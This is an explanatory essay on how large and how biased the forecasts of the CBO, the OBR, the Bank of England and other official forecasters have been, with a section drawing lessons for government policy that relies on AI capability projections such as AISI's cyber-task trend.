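# What the errors of official fiscal and economic forecasts teach AI policy that relies on capability projections

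## What is an official projection, and how does policy come to depend on one?

An official forecast is one that a public body publishes and that government decisions formally rely on. Finance ministers need such forecasts because they have to set taxes and spending before anyone knows how fast the economy will grow. Central banks need them because a change in interest rates takes time to affect prices. Budget offices and central banks have published forecasts for decades, and many now also publish studies comparing their forecasts with the outturns, the values later recorded.

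Governments increasingly want the same kind of guidance about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in a few years, how much they will add to economic growth and what harm they may cause. AI forecasters have a short record, but budget forecasters have had much longer to learn how their forecasts go wrong and what then happens to the policies based on them.

### Three forecasting bodies

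The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures from the President's budget office. CBO projects federal revenue, spending and deficits for the current year and the next ten, along with growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. These projections form its "baseline", which assumes that current laws generally stay in place. CBO told Congress in 2018 that the budget committees typically start from the baseline when they draft their annual plan. CBO's analysts also measure the cost of proposed laws against it. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, they estimate the cost of between 600 and 800 bills in a typical year, plus about 400 that the House of Representatives handles by a faster procedure. These estimates are only advisory, but they gain force because Congress can use CBO's baseline to decide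 whether its budget rules apply to a bill.

Policy in the United Kingdom is tied more closely to the forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is an independent fiscal institution, a public body outside ministers' control that makes or checks budget forecasts. It publishes five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances twice a year. In HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the government adopts these as its own official forecasts and promises to explain to Parliament if it disagrees with them. The charter also sets the "fiscal mandate", which requires the current budget, roughly revenue minus day-to-day spending, to be in surplus in 2029-30. Because nobody can observe that outcome in 2026, the OBR uses its forecast to judge whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting the target under current policy. Since the Finance Act 2026,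 it has had to make this assessment once a year.

At the October 2026 Budget, the government passed its fiscal test by £15 billion, a margin economists call headroom, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Receipts and spending are each forecast to exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast period, so this headroom is about 1 per cent of either. Had the OBR forecast only slightly lower receipts, the government would have failed the test and the chancellor would have faced pressure to raise taxes or cut spending.

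The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the UK's main policy interest rate, to keep consumer price inflation at 2 per cent. Four times a year it publishes projections of inflation, growth, unemployment and spare capacity up to three years ahead. The committee weighs these projections with other evidence before it votes. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the projections are now baselines that a majority of members finds reasonable, a slightly lower status than the "best collective judgement" they represented until recently.

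### Forecast, conditional projection, scenario, target

People often use these words interchangeably, but they commit a forecaster to different things.

A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects. The OBR's central forecast, the single path it publishes as the middle of the possible outcomes, is for inflation of 3½ per cent in 2027. If inflation turns out to be 2 per cent, the forecast will have been wrong.

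A conditional projection is a statement of what would follow from certain assumptions, whether or not the forecaster believes them. The Bank of England's staff assume that Bank Rate will follow the path financial markets expect, although the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets the rate and may choose a different path. If the projection shows inflation staying above the 2 per cent target, the committee has a reason to raise rates further than markets expect. If it does so and the policy works, inflation will come in below the projection, and the miss will be a sign that the policy succeeded.

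A scenario describes what would follow if stated conditions held, and it need not have a probability attached. The OBR has calculated that government borrowing in 2027-28 could be £17 billion above the central forecast if energy prices reach a higher and more sustained peak. The OBR does not predict that peak, but the figure helps the Treasury see how exposed its plans are to such a rise.

A target, such as the Bank's 2 per cent for inflation, is what policymakers want to happen. Missing it may be a policy failure or bad luck, but it is not a forecast error.

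The distinction between a forecast and a conditional projection is less clear than these definitions suggest. The OBR's central forecast also has conditioning assumptions, which its forecasters take as given. For energy, they averaged market prices over the ten working days to 19 August 2026. By the time they finished the report in October, that input was out of date because oil and gas futures had risen again, close to the top of their range since the start of the conflict in the Middle East. Anyone who later scores this forecast will have to decide how much of any error came from energy prices and how much from the OBR's reasoning.

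### How a well-reasoned projection can miss

CBO's analysts have less freedom than most forecasters to choose their assumptions. By statute, they must generally assume that current law continues, including any changes already scheduled in it. *CBO’s Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which US taxpayers could claim up to a limit of $40,000 in 2025. The limit drops to $10,000 after 2029, and CBO builds that drop into its forecast. Congress may well vote to prevent the drop, and then the projection will be wrong even if the analysis was right.

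Sometimes a change in law is widely expected before it passes. In early 2009, private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, which averages about 50 forecasts, said they expected further fiscal stimulus. CBO had to leave it out of the forecast it published shortly before Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act.

The rule makes sense because Congress uses the baseline to see what a bill would change. It could not do that if the baseline already included CBO's guess that the bill would pass.

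Tariffs caused a much larger error in 2025. In June 2024, CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for fiscal year 2025, but the government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariff rates from February onwards (CBO 2026). That projection missed by 61 per cent, compared with a past average of 9 per cent for CBO's budget-year projections of customs duties. CBO's January 2025 update was based on the tariffs in place on 17 January and was still $114 billion too low. CBO's analysts do not try to predict unusual administrative decisions, and they include a proposed change only once the administration has taken clear, official and public action on it.

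Part of any official body's published forecast error reflects what politicians did after the forecast. CBO's January 2025 projection overestimated the deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included, but underestimated it by $13 billion without them. Whether the projection looks too pessimistic or slightly too optimistic therefore depends on whether the President's tariff decisions count as forecast error. CBO counts them because the effects of such decisions are hard to separate out, though it adjusts its projections for new legislation before measuring their accuracy.

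### Measuring the errors

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn. If *e* is the error of one forecast and there are *n* forecasts, the three usual summary measures are:

- Bias, or average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Average absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n, where the bars mean that the sign is dropped
- Root mean square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Here is an invented forecaster who predicted economic growth five years running, with a recession in the third year.

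| Year | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −2.0 | +4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | +4 | 8 | 20 |

Dividing each sum by five gives a bias of +0.8 percentage points, an average absolute error of 1.6 points and a mean squared error of 4, whose square root is 2.0 points.

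Bias, the average error, shows whether a forecaster tends to miss in one direction. It is a poor guide to accuracy because overestimates and underestimates cancel. CBO (2023) warns that a small average error can hide large misses in both directions. The average absolute error gives the typical size of a miss. The root mean square error does too, but squaring gives large misses extra weight, which suits a user for whom one large miss does more harm than several small ones.

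Without the recession year, the bias falls to zero and the other two measures fall to 1.0. That one year produced all of this forecaster's apparent optimism and doubled the root mean square error. Five observations are too few to tell an optimistic forecaster from a sound one whose record includes one recession, and the same problem can arise with any short record.

The square of the root mean square error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (their average squared distance from their own mean). In the example, 4 = 0.64 + 3.36, so most of the inaccuracy comes from scatter rather than bias. CBO normally uses the root mean square error of past forecasts to put a range around its current ones. It switches to another measure when the bias reaches 0.3 of the root mean square error, as it does in the example, where the ratio is 0.4, because past errors then reflect substantial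 bias as well as scatter.

A positive error in a forecast of the budget balance means that the forecast was too optimistic. But CBO reports errors in the *deficit*, so a positive error means that CBO was too pessimistic and expected a bigger deficit than the government ran.

### The AI counterparts

Projections about AI that matter to governments come in three kinds, and they differ in what one would have to measure to check them.

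A capability projection is a statement of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, expressed as a number, a range or a described level. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care recently relied on an assumption of this sort when it adapted the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to test its strategies. It treated high AI capability as a baseline and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows, so which plans it tested, and against what, depended on a view of AI in 2030.

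Projections of economic benefit concern what AI will add to output or productivity. The OBR estimates that borrowing could end up £50 billion lower if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher than forecast, or £40 billion higher if growth were 0.5 points lower. Either change is more than twice the £15 billion of headroom. The estimate covers productivity from any source, but the Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth. The OBR's view of AI could therefore decide whether a chancellor has to raise taxes to meet the mandate.

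Projections of risk often start from a measured trend in a dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models then beat both trends. A minister might want hospital networks secured before models can handle tasks eight times as long as today's. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the first estimate allows two years and the second about fourteen months. The deadline depends on which rate the minister expects to last.

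AISI does not make that extrapolation. It describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and says that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any threshold. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, includes a similar disclaimer about the institute's wider report on AI trends. Anyone who extends the curve to a date is making their own projection, and no public body is responsible for it.

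The UK government publishes measured trends without future dates, and scenarios with dated descriptions but no likelihoods. Neither is a numerical, dated projection of AI capability like the OBR's projections of borrowing. This finding covers only the UK's most prominent AI publications, and an agency in Washington, Brussels or Beijing may have issued such a projection.

The Government Office for Science comes closest to a plain forecast when it finds that by 2030 AI systems will likely work more autonomously and perform a broader range of cognitive tasks. This is probably right, and a department can plan around it. But it includes no figure that anyone could compare with an outturn in 2031, so none of the error measures above would apply to it.

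## How large have the errors of budget offices and central banks been?

Each spring the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the federal budget for the fiscal year that starts in October. On average these projections have missed revenue by 6 per cent, spending by 3 per cent and the deficit by 1.1 per cent of gross domestic product (CBO, 2026). The averages for revenue and the deficit go back to the early or mid-1980s, and the one for spending to 1993. In 2025, errors of that size would have been about $310 billion for revenue, $210 billion for spending and $330 billion for the deficit, which was $1.8 trillion.

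These are average absolute errors, and they leave out most of the effect of laws that Congress passed after each projection.

The averages cover parts of the budget with very different errors. CBO typically misses corporate income tax revenue by 18 per cent and spending on Social Security, the federal pension programme, by 1 per cent. Corporate tax is harder to forecast because profits swing with the economy, whereas most of next year's pensioners are already drawing their pensions. Share prices also affect revenue, because investors who sell at higher prices pay more tax on their gains. In fiscal year 2025 CBO underestimated individual income tax by $163 billion, probably in part because the companies in the S&P 500 index were worth 30 per cent more at the end of the year than when CBO prepared its forecast.

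The errors also vary widely in size from year to year. The figures in the table come from CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* page and its annual reviews, including the review of fiscal year 2023 and *The Accuracy of CBO’s Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Projected revenue | Projected spending | Projected deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% too low | 5% too low | Too high by 0.8% of GDP |
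| 2023 | About $0.4 trillion too high | 9% too low | Too low by 3.9% of GDP |
| 2024 | 1% too low | 6% too low | Too low by 1.1% of GDP |
| 2025 | 6% too low | 2% too low | Too high by 0.7% of GDP |

The deficit is spending minus revenue, so errors in the same direction partly cancel out. For 2022, CBO underestimated both spending and revenue by a wide margin, but its deficit projection was still within 1 per cent of GDP of the actual figure. For 2023, it projected too little spending and too much revenue, and so underestimated the deficit by $1.0 trillion.

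Over these four years, CBO's deficit projections were too low by an average of 0.9 per cent of GDP because of one bad year, 2023. *An Evaluation of CBO’s Projections of Deficits and Debt* (2024), which covers projections from 1984 to 2023, found that CBO has tended to overestimate deficits, so the four-year average is not evidence of a lasting bias toward underestimating them.

### Do errors grow with the horizon?

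CBO also scores the economic forecasts behind its budget projections. CBO updated that record in July 2025, comparing its forecasts from as early as 1976 with those of the Administration and of two surveys of private forecasters. It scores each forecast over its first two years and its first five. The 2023 edition gives these root mean square errors, in percentage points:

| | CBO, two years | Administration, two years | Blue Chip, two years | CBO, five years | Administration, five years | Blue Chip, five years |
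|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

CBO's five-year errors for growth and inflation are smaller than its two-year errors because it compares averages over the whole window. In January 2017, for example, it projected average growth of 2.2 per cent for 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6 per cent, so CBO recorded an error of −0.4 percentage points. Over five years, a slump and a recovery can largely offset each other, so the forecaster only has to get the trend right.

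A smaller error in the growth rate can still produce a larger error in the size of the economy if it lasts longer. If growth is 1.3 points a year higher than forecast for two years, GDP ends up about 2.6 per cent larger than expected. If it is 1.1 points higher for five years, the gap is about 5.6 per cent. Tax revenue depends on the size of the economy, so budget errors also grow with the length of the forecast. On average, CBO has overestimated revenue by 1.2 per cent for the budget year, which starts a few months after the projection, and by 5.6 per cent for the sixth year. These figures measure bias, so they reflect CBO's tendency to overestimate revenue as well as the greater difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

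Averaging does not help when forecasters miss the trend. US interest rates fell for decades, and CBO's forecasts of the three-month rate were too high by an average of 0.5 percentage points over two years and 1.2 over five.

The size of the Bank of England's inflation forecast errors has varied more between periods than between forecast horizons. The Bank reports that in 2015–19 the root mean square error was 0.6 percentage points one year ahead and 0.5 points three years ahead. In 2022–25 the figures were 3.7 and 4.8. Anyone who had used the earlier record to estimate the likely size of later errors would have greatly underestimated them.

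### Recessions, productivity and oil

CBO traces its largest errors to a few kinds of event, and other forecasters missed the same ones.

One source of error is turning points in the business cycle. Forecasts made just before a recession tend to be too optimistic because few people see it coming. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait helped cause a recession in 1990, and the pandemic caused another in 2020. The data can take many months to show that a recession has begun. Forecasters then have to guess how deep it will be and how fast the economy will recover. Until the early 1990s, the US economy usually grew rapidly for several quarters after a recession. Later recoveries were much slower, and forecasters who expected the old pattern overestimated growth again.

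Changes in productivity growth cause less dramatic errors that last longer. Output per hour in US businesses grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the 25 years to 1973, and then by about 1.5 per cent a year until the mid-1990s. Over a decade, the first rate raises output per hour by 32 per cent and the second by 16 per cent. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected the old rate to return, so their growth forecasts for the second half of the decade were too high. In 1997 productivity growth rose to more than 3 per cent a year, and forecasters underestimated it for several years. Around 2006 it fell to 1.4 per cent, for reasons that economists still do not fully understand.

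The 1997 change is the closest precedent for projections of what AI will add to growth. CBO attributes it to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to firms' heavy investment in the new equipment. Personal computers had been in offices for well over a decade by then. Forecasters could not infer from the technology's importance when it would raise productivity, or how long the boost would last.

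Oil prices are hard to forecast for a different reason. Drivers cannot quickly replace their cars and producers cannot quickly open new wells, so a modest disruption to supply can change the price a lot. The Iranian Revolution in 1979 and the start of the Iran–Iraq War in 1980 pushed up oil prices, and CBO and the Administration had both forecast too little inflation. Forecasts made in early 2021, before the price rises of 2022, also underestimated inflation. Forecasters could not have predicted the start of a war with a better economic model. Evidence about productivity, by contrast, arrived steadily, but it took years to tell a new trend from a few unusual quarters.

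### How the UK borrowed £65 billion more than forecast

In March 2024, weeks before the 2024-25 fiscal year began, the OBR forecast that the UK public sector would borrow £87 billion that year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) records actual borrowing of £152 billion. The £65 billion gap equalled 2 per cent of GDP. The OBR's forecast from a year earlier, £85 billion, was slightly further off.

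The OBR sorts its errors on each tax and type of spending by cause. Adding them up gives the following breakdown, in billions of pounds. A plus sign means the item pushed borrowing above the forecast.

| Cause | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changes after the forecast | +53 | +25 |
| Economic conditions | −28 | −2 |
| Changes in what counts as public sector | +2 | +2 |
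| Everything else | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

Ministers caused a large part of both misses. After March 2023 they cut National Insurance, a tax on earnings, at a cost of about £19 billion in 2024-25. At the October 2024 Budget they substantially increased departmental spending, which accounts for most of the £25 billion in the last column. The OBR must base its forecast on the government's stated policy, so it could not have included these decisions.

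Inflation and wages were higher than the OBR expected in both its March 2023 and March 2024 forecasts. This reduced borrowing, because it raised tax receipts more than spending. Compared with the March 2023 forecast, it added £40 billion to spending, mainly through interest on government debt, and £68 billion to tax receipts. Compared with the March 2024 forecast, it added £18 billion to spending and £20 billion to receipts.

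The OBR nevertheless attributes the misses largely to the 2022 energy shock and the government's response to it. Both accounts can be right. Departments receive fixed cash budgets, so inflation reduced what they could buy, and ministers later topped the budgets up. On that view, the shock caused some of the £25 billion, but nobody can say how much without knowing what ministers would have spent if prices had been stable.

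The OBR already knew about the energy shock when it made its March 2023 forecast, because Russia had invaded Ukraine more than a year earlier, but it misjudged how long the effects would last. In March 2022 it had assumed that knock-on effects, such as workers winning higher pay to cover their bills, would add 25 per cent to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. It later revised this to nearer 50 per cent. In March 2023 it still expected inflation to average 0.6 per cent in 2024-25, but it averaged 2.4 per cent.

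"Everything else" is the largest item in the March 2024 column, and the closest to an error in the OBR's own modelling. About half of the £40 billion was spending and half was tax. Small companies paid less corporation tax than the OBR's models implied, and self-employed people and partners in firms paid less income tax. Departments spent more of their investment budgets than the OBR expected. The item was no smaller for the March 2024 forecast than for the one before, even though the OBR had another year of data.

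This item is a residual, though, so it also includes errors in the other rows. For some taxes the OBR has no detailed way to separate the effect of the economy, so it assumes that receipts rise by 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the cash value of GDP. A different assumption would move billions of pounds from one row to another without changing the total.

The causes of an error in a growth forecast can be even harder to separate. In October 2024 the OBR forecast growth of 2 per cent for 2025, including roughly half a percentage point from the Budget's extra spending. The economy grew by 1.4 per cent. Either the Budget did less for growth than the OBR thought or the economy was weaker to begin with, and one year's data isn't enough to tell which.

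### Right on borrowing, wrong on everything behind it

The OBR had also published a projection for 2024-25 in July 2020, early in the pandemic. It called this a central scenario and not a forecast, because so much was uncertain. The scenario put borrowing at £116 billion, which was £36 billion too low. That was a much smaller error than in the forecast made weeks before the year began, even though the scenario was made almost five years ahead and before there was a vaccine.

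The OBR underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, each about a sixth of the actual figure. Because borrowing is spending minus receipts, the two errors nearly cancelled out in the borrowing forecast.

This was partly to be expected, since unexpectedly high inflation contributed to both errors. The OBR forecast that prices would rise by 7.7 per cent over the five years, but they rose by 23.8 per cent. Inflation raised the cost of benefits and debt interest, but also wages and therefore income tax. Ministers also increased departmental budgets, and from April 2021 they froze the income levels at which people start to pay tax or move to a higher rate, so that more of each pay rise went to the Treasury. Nothing guaranteed that those decisions would roughly offset each other.

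The scenario would have prepared a Treasury official interested only in borrowing fairly well, but one planning the cost of public services would have been wrong by hundreds of billions of pounds. Whether the scenario's debt figure was too high or too low depends on the unit. In 2024-25 the public sector owed £173 billion more than in the scenario, but debt was 93 per cent of GDP, below the projected 102 per cent, because inflation had raised the cash value of GDP so much.

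An accurate forecast of one headline number is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood what was going on. An evaluation also needs to check the components and the assumptions about prices and policy.

### The Bank of England's 8-point miss

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of the year and then return gradually to the 2 per cent target. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Over the last quarter of 2022, it was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast.

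To find out why, the Bank of England's staff used an economic model to recalculate the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices in place of the assumed ones. The Bank had taken its assumptions from financial markets, and the price of gas in the third quarter of 2022 was more than four times what those markets had implied. With the actual prices, the inflation forecast would have been about 4 percentage points higher, which accounts for half of the error.

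The staff attribute most of the rest to the prices of other imports, which rose when factories and ports could not keep up with demand after the pandemic. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, these price rises would have added almost 1 point, but the staff think they added about 3 because firms passed on their costs faster and more fully than in the past.

This explanation is plausible, but the staff worked it out with hindsight. They ran the energy counterfactual on a model that the Bank had since improved in light of the shock, and they got the 2 extra points for imports by looking back at which prices had risen. A forecaster in August 2021 who knew the future price of gas, but had only the models of the time, might have predicted less of the rise.

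Energy prices also don't explain the later errors, because inflation and wage growth continued to exceed the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts after energy prices had fallen back. The Bank's staff suspect that workers were making up for lost pay, and that firms and workers may have permanently changed how they set prices and wages.

The Bank's staff also tested whether other methods would have done better, comparing its forecasts for 2015–25 with the average of outside forecasters and with the forecasts of three models that used only the data available at the time. One of the models, an autoregression, is a simple equation that extrapolates a series from its own recent values. Another is COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run without staff adjustments. The table shows the root mean square error of each alternative divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

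| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | n/a | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment: outside forecasters | n/a | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The staff conclude that none of the alternatives would have outperformed the Bank over the decade. That is fair overall, but there are exceptions. COMPASS alone was slightly better than the Bank at forecasting inflation two and three years ahead. The simple equation's error on current-quarter unemployment was less than a third of the Bank's. The Bank attributes this partly to the government's repeated extensions of its pandemic job-support scheme, but acknowledges that its errors were relatively large at other times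 too.

The same figures also show that the Bank's economists, even with all their models and data, forecast inflation two or three years ahead no more accurately than an equation based only on past inflation.

### Do large errors prove bad forecasting?

Some things are harder to forecast than others, so an institution that misses inflation by 8 points, or borrowing by £65 billion, is not necessarily bad at its job. A fair test compares forecasters who faced the same events with the same information.

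CBO does reasonably well on that test. It ran statistical comparisons between its forecasts and the Administration's for ten economic variables over both windows, and found its own significantly more accurate in 4 of the 20 cases and the Administration's in none. When CBO's forecasts were compared with the Blue Chip average of private forecasters, each was significantly more accurate in 1 of 16 cases. The Bank's comparison gives a similar result, since its peers' errors also grew after 2020.

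Performing as well as competing forecasts is still weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because forecasters can share a mistake. The Bank gave COMPASS and one of the other models the same market-based paths for energy prices and interest rates it used. When the path for gas prices proved wrong, those models' forecasts were wrong too. The comparison shows that the Bank's staff made reasonable use of their inputs, but it doesn't test whether better inputs were available.

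The OBR's March 2023 forecast was a clearer failure. It put inflation in 2024 at 0.9 per cent, while the typical outside forecaster had said 2.4 per cent a month earlier. Inflation turned out to be 2.5 per cent. The outside forecasters were also closer on growth, which was 1.1 per cent. They had expected 1.0 per cent and the OBR 1.8 per cent. Energy prices were changing quickly and the outside forecasters may have assumed different ones, but the size of the gap suggests that the OBR could have done better.

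Yet the outside forecasters' better view of the economy did not help them forecast borrowing. They expected borrowing of 2.7 per cent of GDP in 2024-25 and the OBR expected 2.9 per cent, but it turned out to be 5.2 per cent. This fits the breakdown above, in which policy changes and the unexplained residual, rather than the economy, accounted for the error.

A forecaster can also be tested without comparing it with rivals. If adding a constant to its forecasts or multiplying them by a fixed factor would have improved them, the forecaster was wasting information. The Bank's staff applied this test to its forecasts for 2015–25. The inflation forecasts, which contained the 8-point miss, passed at every horizon up to two years. The unemployment forecasts failed at every horizon, although in 2022–25 they were typically within 1 percentage point of the actual rate. The staff needed the whole decade's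 results to calculate the best correction, so a forecaster in 2015 could not have applied it. Even so, the Bank had more to learn from its small, regular errors on unemployment than from the size of the inflation miss.

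## Why do official forecasts lean towards optimism, and does independence cure it?

A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction can correct for it, unless somebody gains from the error. Finance ministers often gain, because an optimistic budget forecast lets them put off tax rises and spending cuts.

The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries to find out how common such optimism is (*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, 2011). Twenty-six of the countries were European, mainly because the European Union's budget rules lead governments there to publish forecasts. The other seven were Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. A positive error in the table means that the forecast was too optimistic.

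| Forecast horizon | Average error, budget balance (% of GDP) | Average error, economic growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Any forecaster makes larger errors further ahead, but without bias the average error would stay near zero. Frankel argues that it rises because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. For the US and the UK, the average error three years ahead was about 3 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of their actual deficits. In effect, both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear within three years. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

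Many of the European three-year records cover only 2001 to 2009, so one severe recession may account for much of their apparent optimism.

### Why the bias grows in booms

When the economy is booming, tax revenue is high and a forecaster has to decide how much of it will last. The government can afford to spend the money if the boom reflects a permanent improvement, but should save it if the boom is temporary. The evidence is usually ambiguous at the time, and ministers strongly prefer the conclusion that the improvement is permanent.

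Frankel compared forecast errors with how far each country's output was above or below its long-run trend when officials made the forecast. When output was on trend, officials overestimated the budget balance three years ahead by 1.4 per cent of GDP. Each 1 per cent of output above trend added 0.3 percentage points to that error. A government forecasting from 4 per cent above trend would have overestimated its balance by about 2.5 per cent of GDP.

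The errors in growth forecasts followed the same pattern and help explain the budget errors. When growth fell 1 percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a per cent of GDP. Officials were also too optimistic in slumps, overestimating how soon the economy would recover.

In 2001 the White House projected budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel argues that this projection did much to persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a cumulative deficit of about the same size.

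The link between booms and optimistic forecasts is probably weaker than it looks, though. Frankel measures booms against a smooth trend fitted to GDP, and fitting such a trend normally uses figures from later years. A year just before a crash then counts as a boom partly because of the crash, which also makes that year's forecasts look optimistic. Officials in 2007 did not have those later figures. Even with the benefit of hindsight, the state of the economy accounts for at most 11 per cent of the variation in the budget errors.

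### How to meet a deficit limit without cutting the deficit

The Stability and Growth Pact limits budget deficits in euro area countries to 3 per cent of GDP. Suppose a finance ministry there expects a deficit of 4 per cent next year. Ministers could raise taxes or cut spending by 1 per cent of GDP, but voters would notice. They could instead forecast growth about 2 points faster, which on Frankel's estimate would also improve the projected balance by 1 per cent of GDP. Less conspicuously, they could raise the growth forecast a little, assume slightly better tax collection and trim the spending projections.

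The budget now meets the limit on paper, so ministers change nothing. A year later the deficit is still 4 per cent. Ministers blame unexpectedly weak growth, and nobody can disprove this because nobody can prove what an unbiased forecast would have been. Then they publish a new forecast in which the deficit falls below 3 per cent next year.

In 2000, the Greek government forecast that its deficit would fall below 2 per cent of GDP in one year and below 1 per cent in two, and become a surplus in three (Frankel and Schreger 2013, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*). The deficit instead rose to between 4 and 5 per cent. The government published similarly optimistic forecasts every year for the next ten years.

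Frankel found that governments subject to the pact made more optimistic budget forecasts two years ahead than other governments did, by 0.9 per cent of GDP. At one and three years the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The extra optimism came in booms. For each 1 per cent of output above trend, governments under the pact overestimated their balance two years ahead by a further 0.5 per cent of GDP, about twice the figure for all 33 countries.

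These comparisons do not prove that the pact caused the bias. Italy and other Mediterranean countries struggled most to meet the euro's entry conditions, and they might have published optimistic forecasts under any rules.

Frankel and Schreger have better evidence, because they looked at where forecasts fell in relation to the 3 per cent deficit limit. Between 1999 and 2007, euro-area governments rarely forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead, and many of their forecasts fell just inside it. Actual deficits showed no such break at 3 per cent, and neither did private forecasts for the same countries. Optimism about the economy would not explain a break at exactly that point, so officials probably adjusted the forecasts to comply with the rule.

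A budget target does not always have this effect. In the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but Frankel found no such bias in their budget forecasts. He suggests that admission depended on the deficits they actually ran, so a flattering budget forecast would not have helped them. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because its government wanted to be sure of meeting a balanced-budget target. Both cases suggest that the direction of the bias depends on whether a government is judged on its forecast or on the actual result.

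### Would private forecasters do better?

One remedy would be to make governments use forecasts from people with no budget to defend. Frankel and Schreger tested this idea with data from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters every month. They paired each official forecast with the average private forecast made within three months of it. Their sample covers 31 countries, but they could compare one-year-ahead budget forecasts for only 20 of them and two-year-ahead budget forecasts for only 17.

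| | Average official error | Average private error |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Growth, one year ahead (percentage points) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Growth, two years ahead (percentage points) | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Private forecasters were only a little less optimistic than governments. Using their figures would have removed about a quarter of the two-year bias in budget forecasts and a seventh of that in growth forecasts. Private forecasters, who had much less reason to make the budget look good, therefore shared most of the optimism that Frankel found in governments. Some of that optimism was an honest failure to foresee the financial crisis.

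A gap between government and private forecasts is still a useful warning. For every 1 per cent of GDP by which a government was more optimistic than private forecasters about next year's budget, its forecast later proved too optimistic by 0.9 per cent of GDP. For forecasts two years ahead, the figure was 0.6 per cent. But when Frankel and Schreger allowed for lasting differences between countries, the two-year relationship was no longer statistically significant. The gap is better for identifying habitually optimistic governments than for detecting when a government has become more optimistic than usual.

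### Chile's expert panels

In 2000 Chile adopted a budget rule that takes away from ministers the judgements they would be most tempted to skew. The government sets a target for the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if output and the price of copper, the country's main export, were at their long-run levels. It may run a larger deficit only when output is below trend or the copper price is below its ten-year trend. When both are above trend, it must save the extra revenue.

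Somebody has to estimate the trends in output and the copper price, and a minister who wanted to spend a copper windfall would be tempted to call the higher price permanent. Chile gives the job to two panels of outside experts. Every year, one panel estimates how far output is from its trend and the other estimates the medium-term price of copper. Elected politicians still decide what to tax and where to spend.

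Copper prices rose strongly between 2003 and 2008, and Chile's government saved most of the extra revenue. By 2007 it was a net creditor. Its refusal to spend more helped push its poll ratings very low. When the global recession arrived in 2009, the government used its savings to increase spending, and the president's popularity recovered dramatically.

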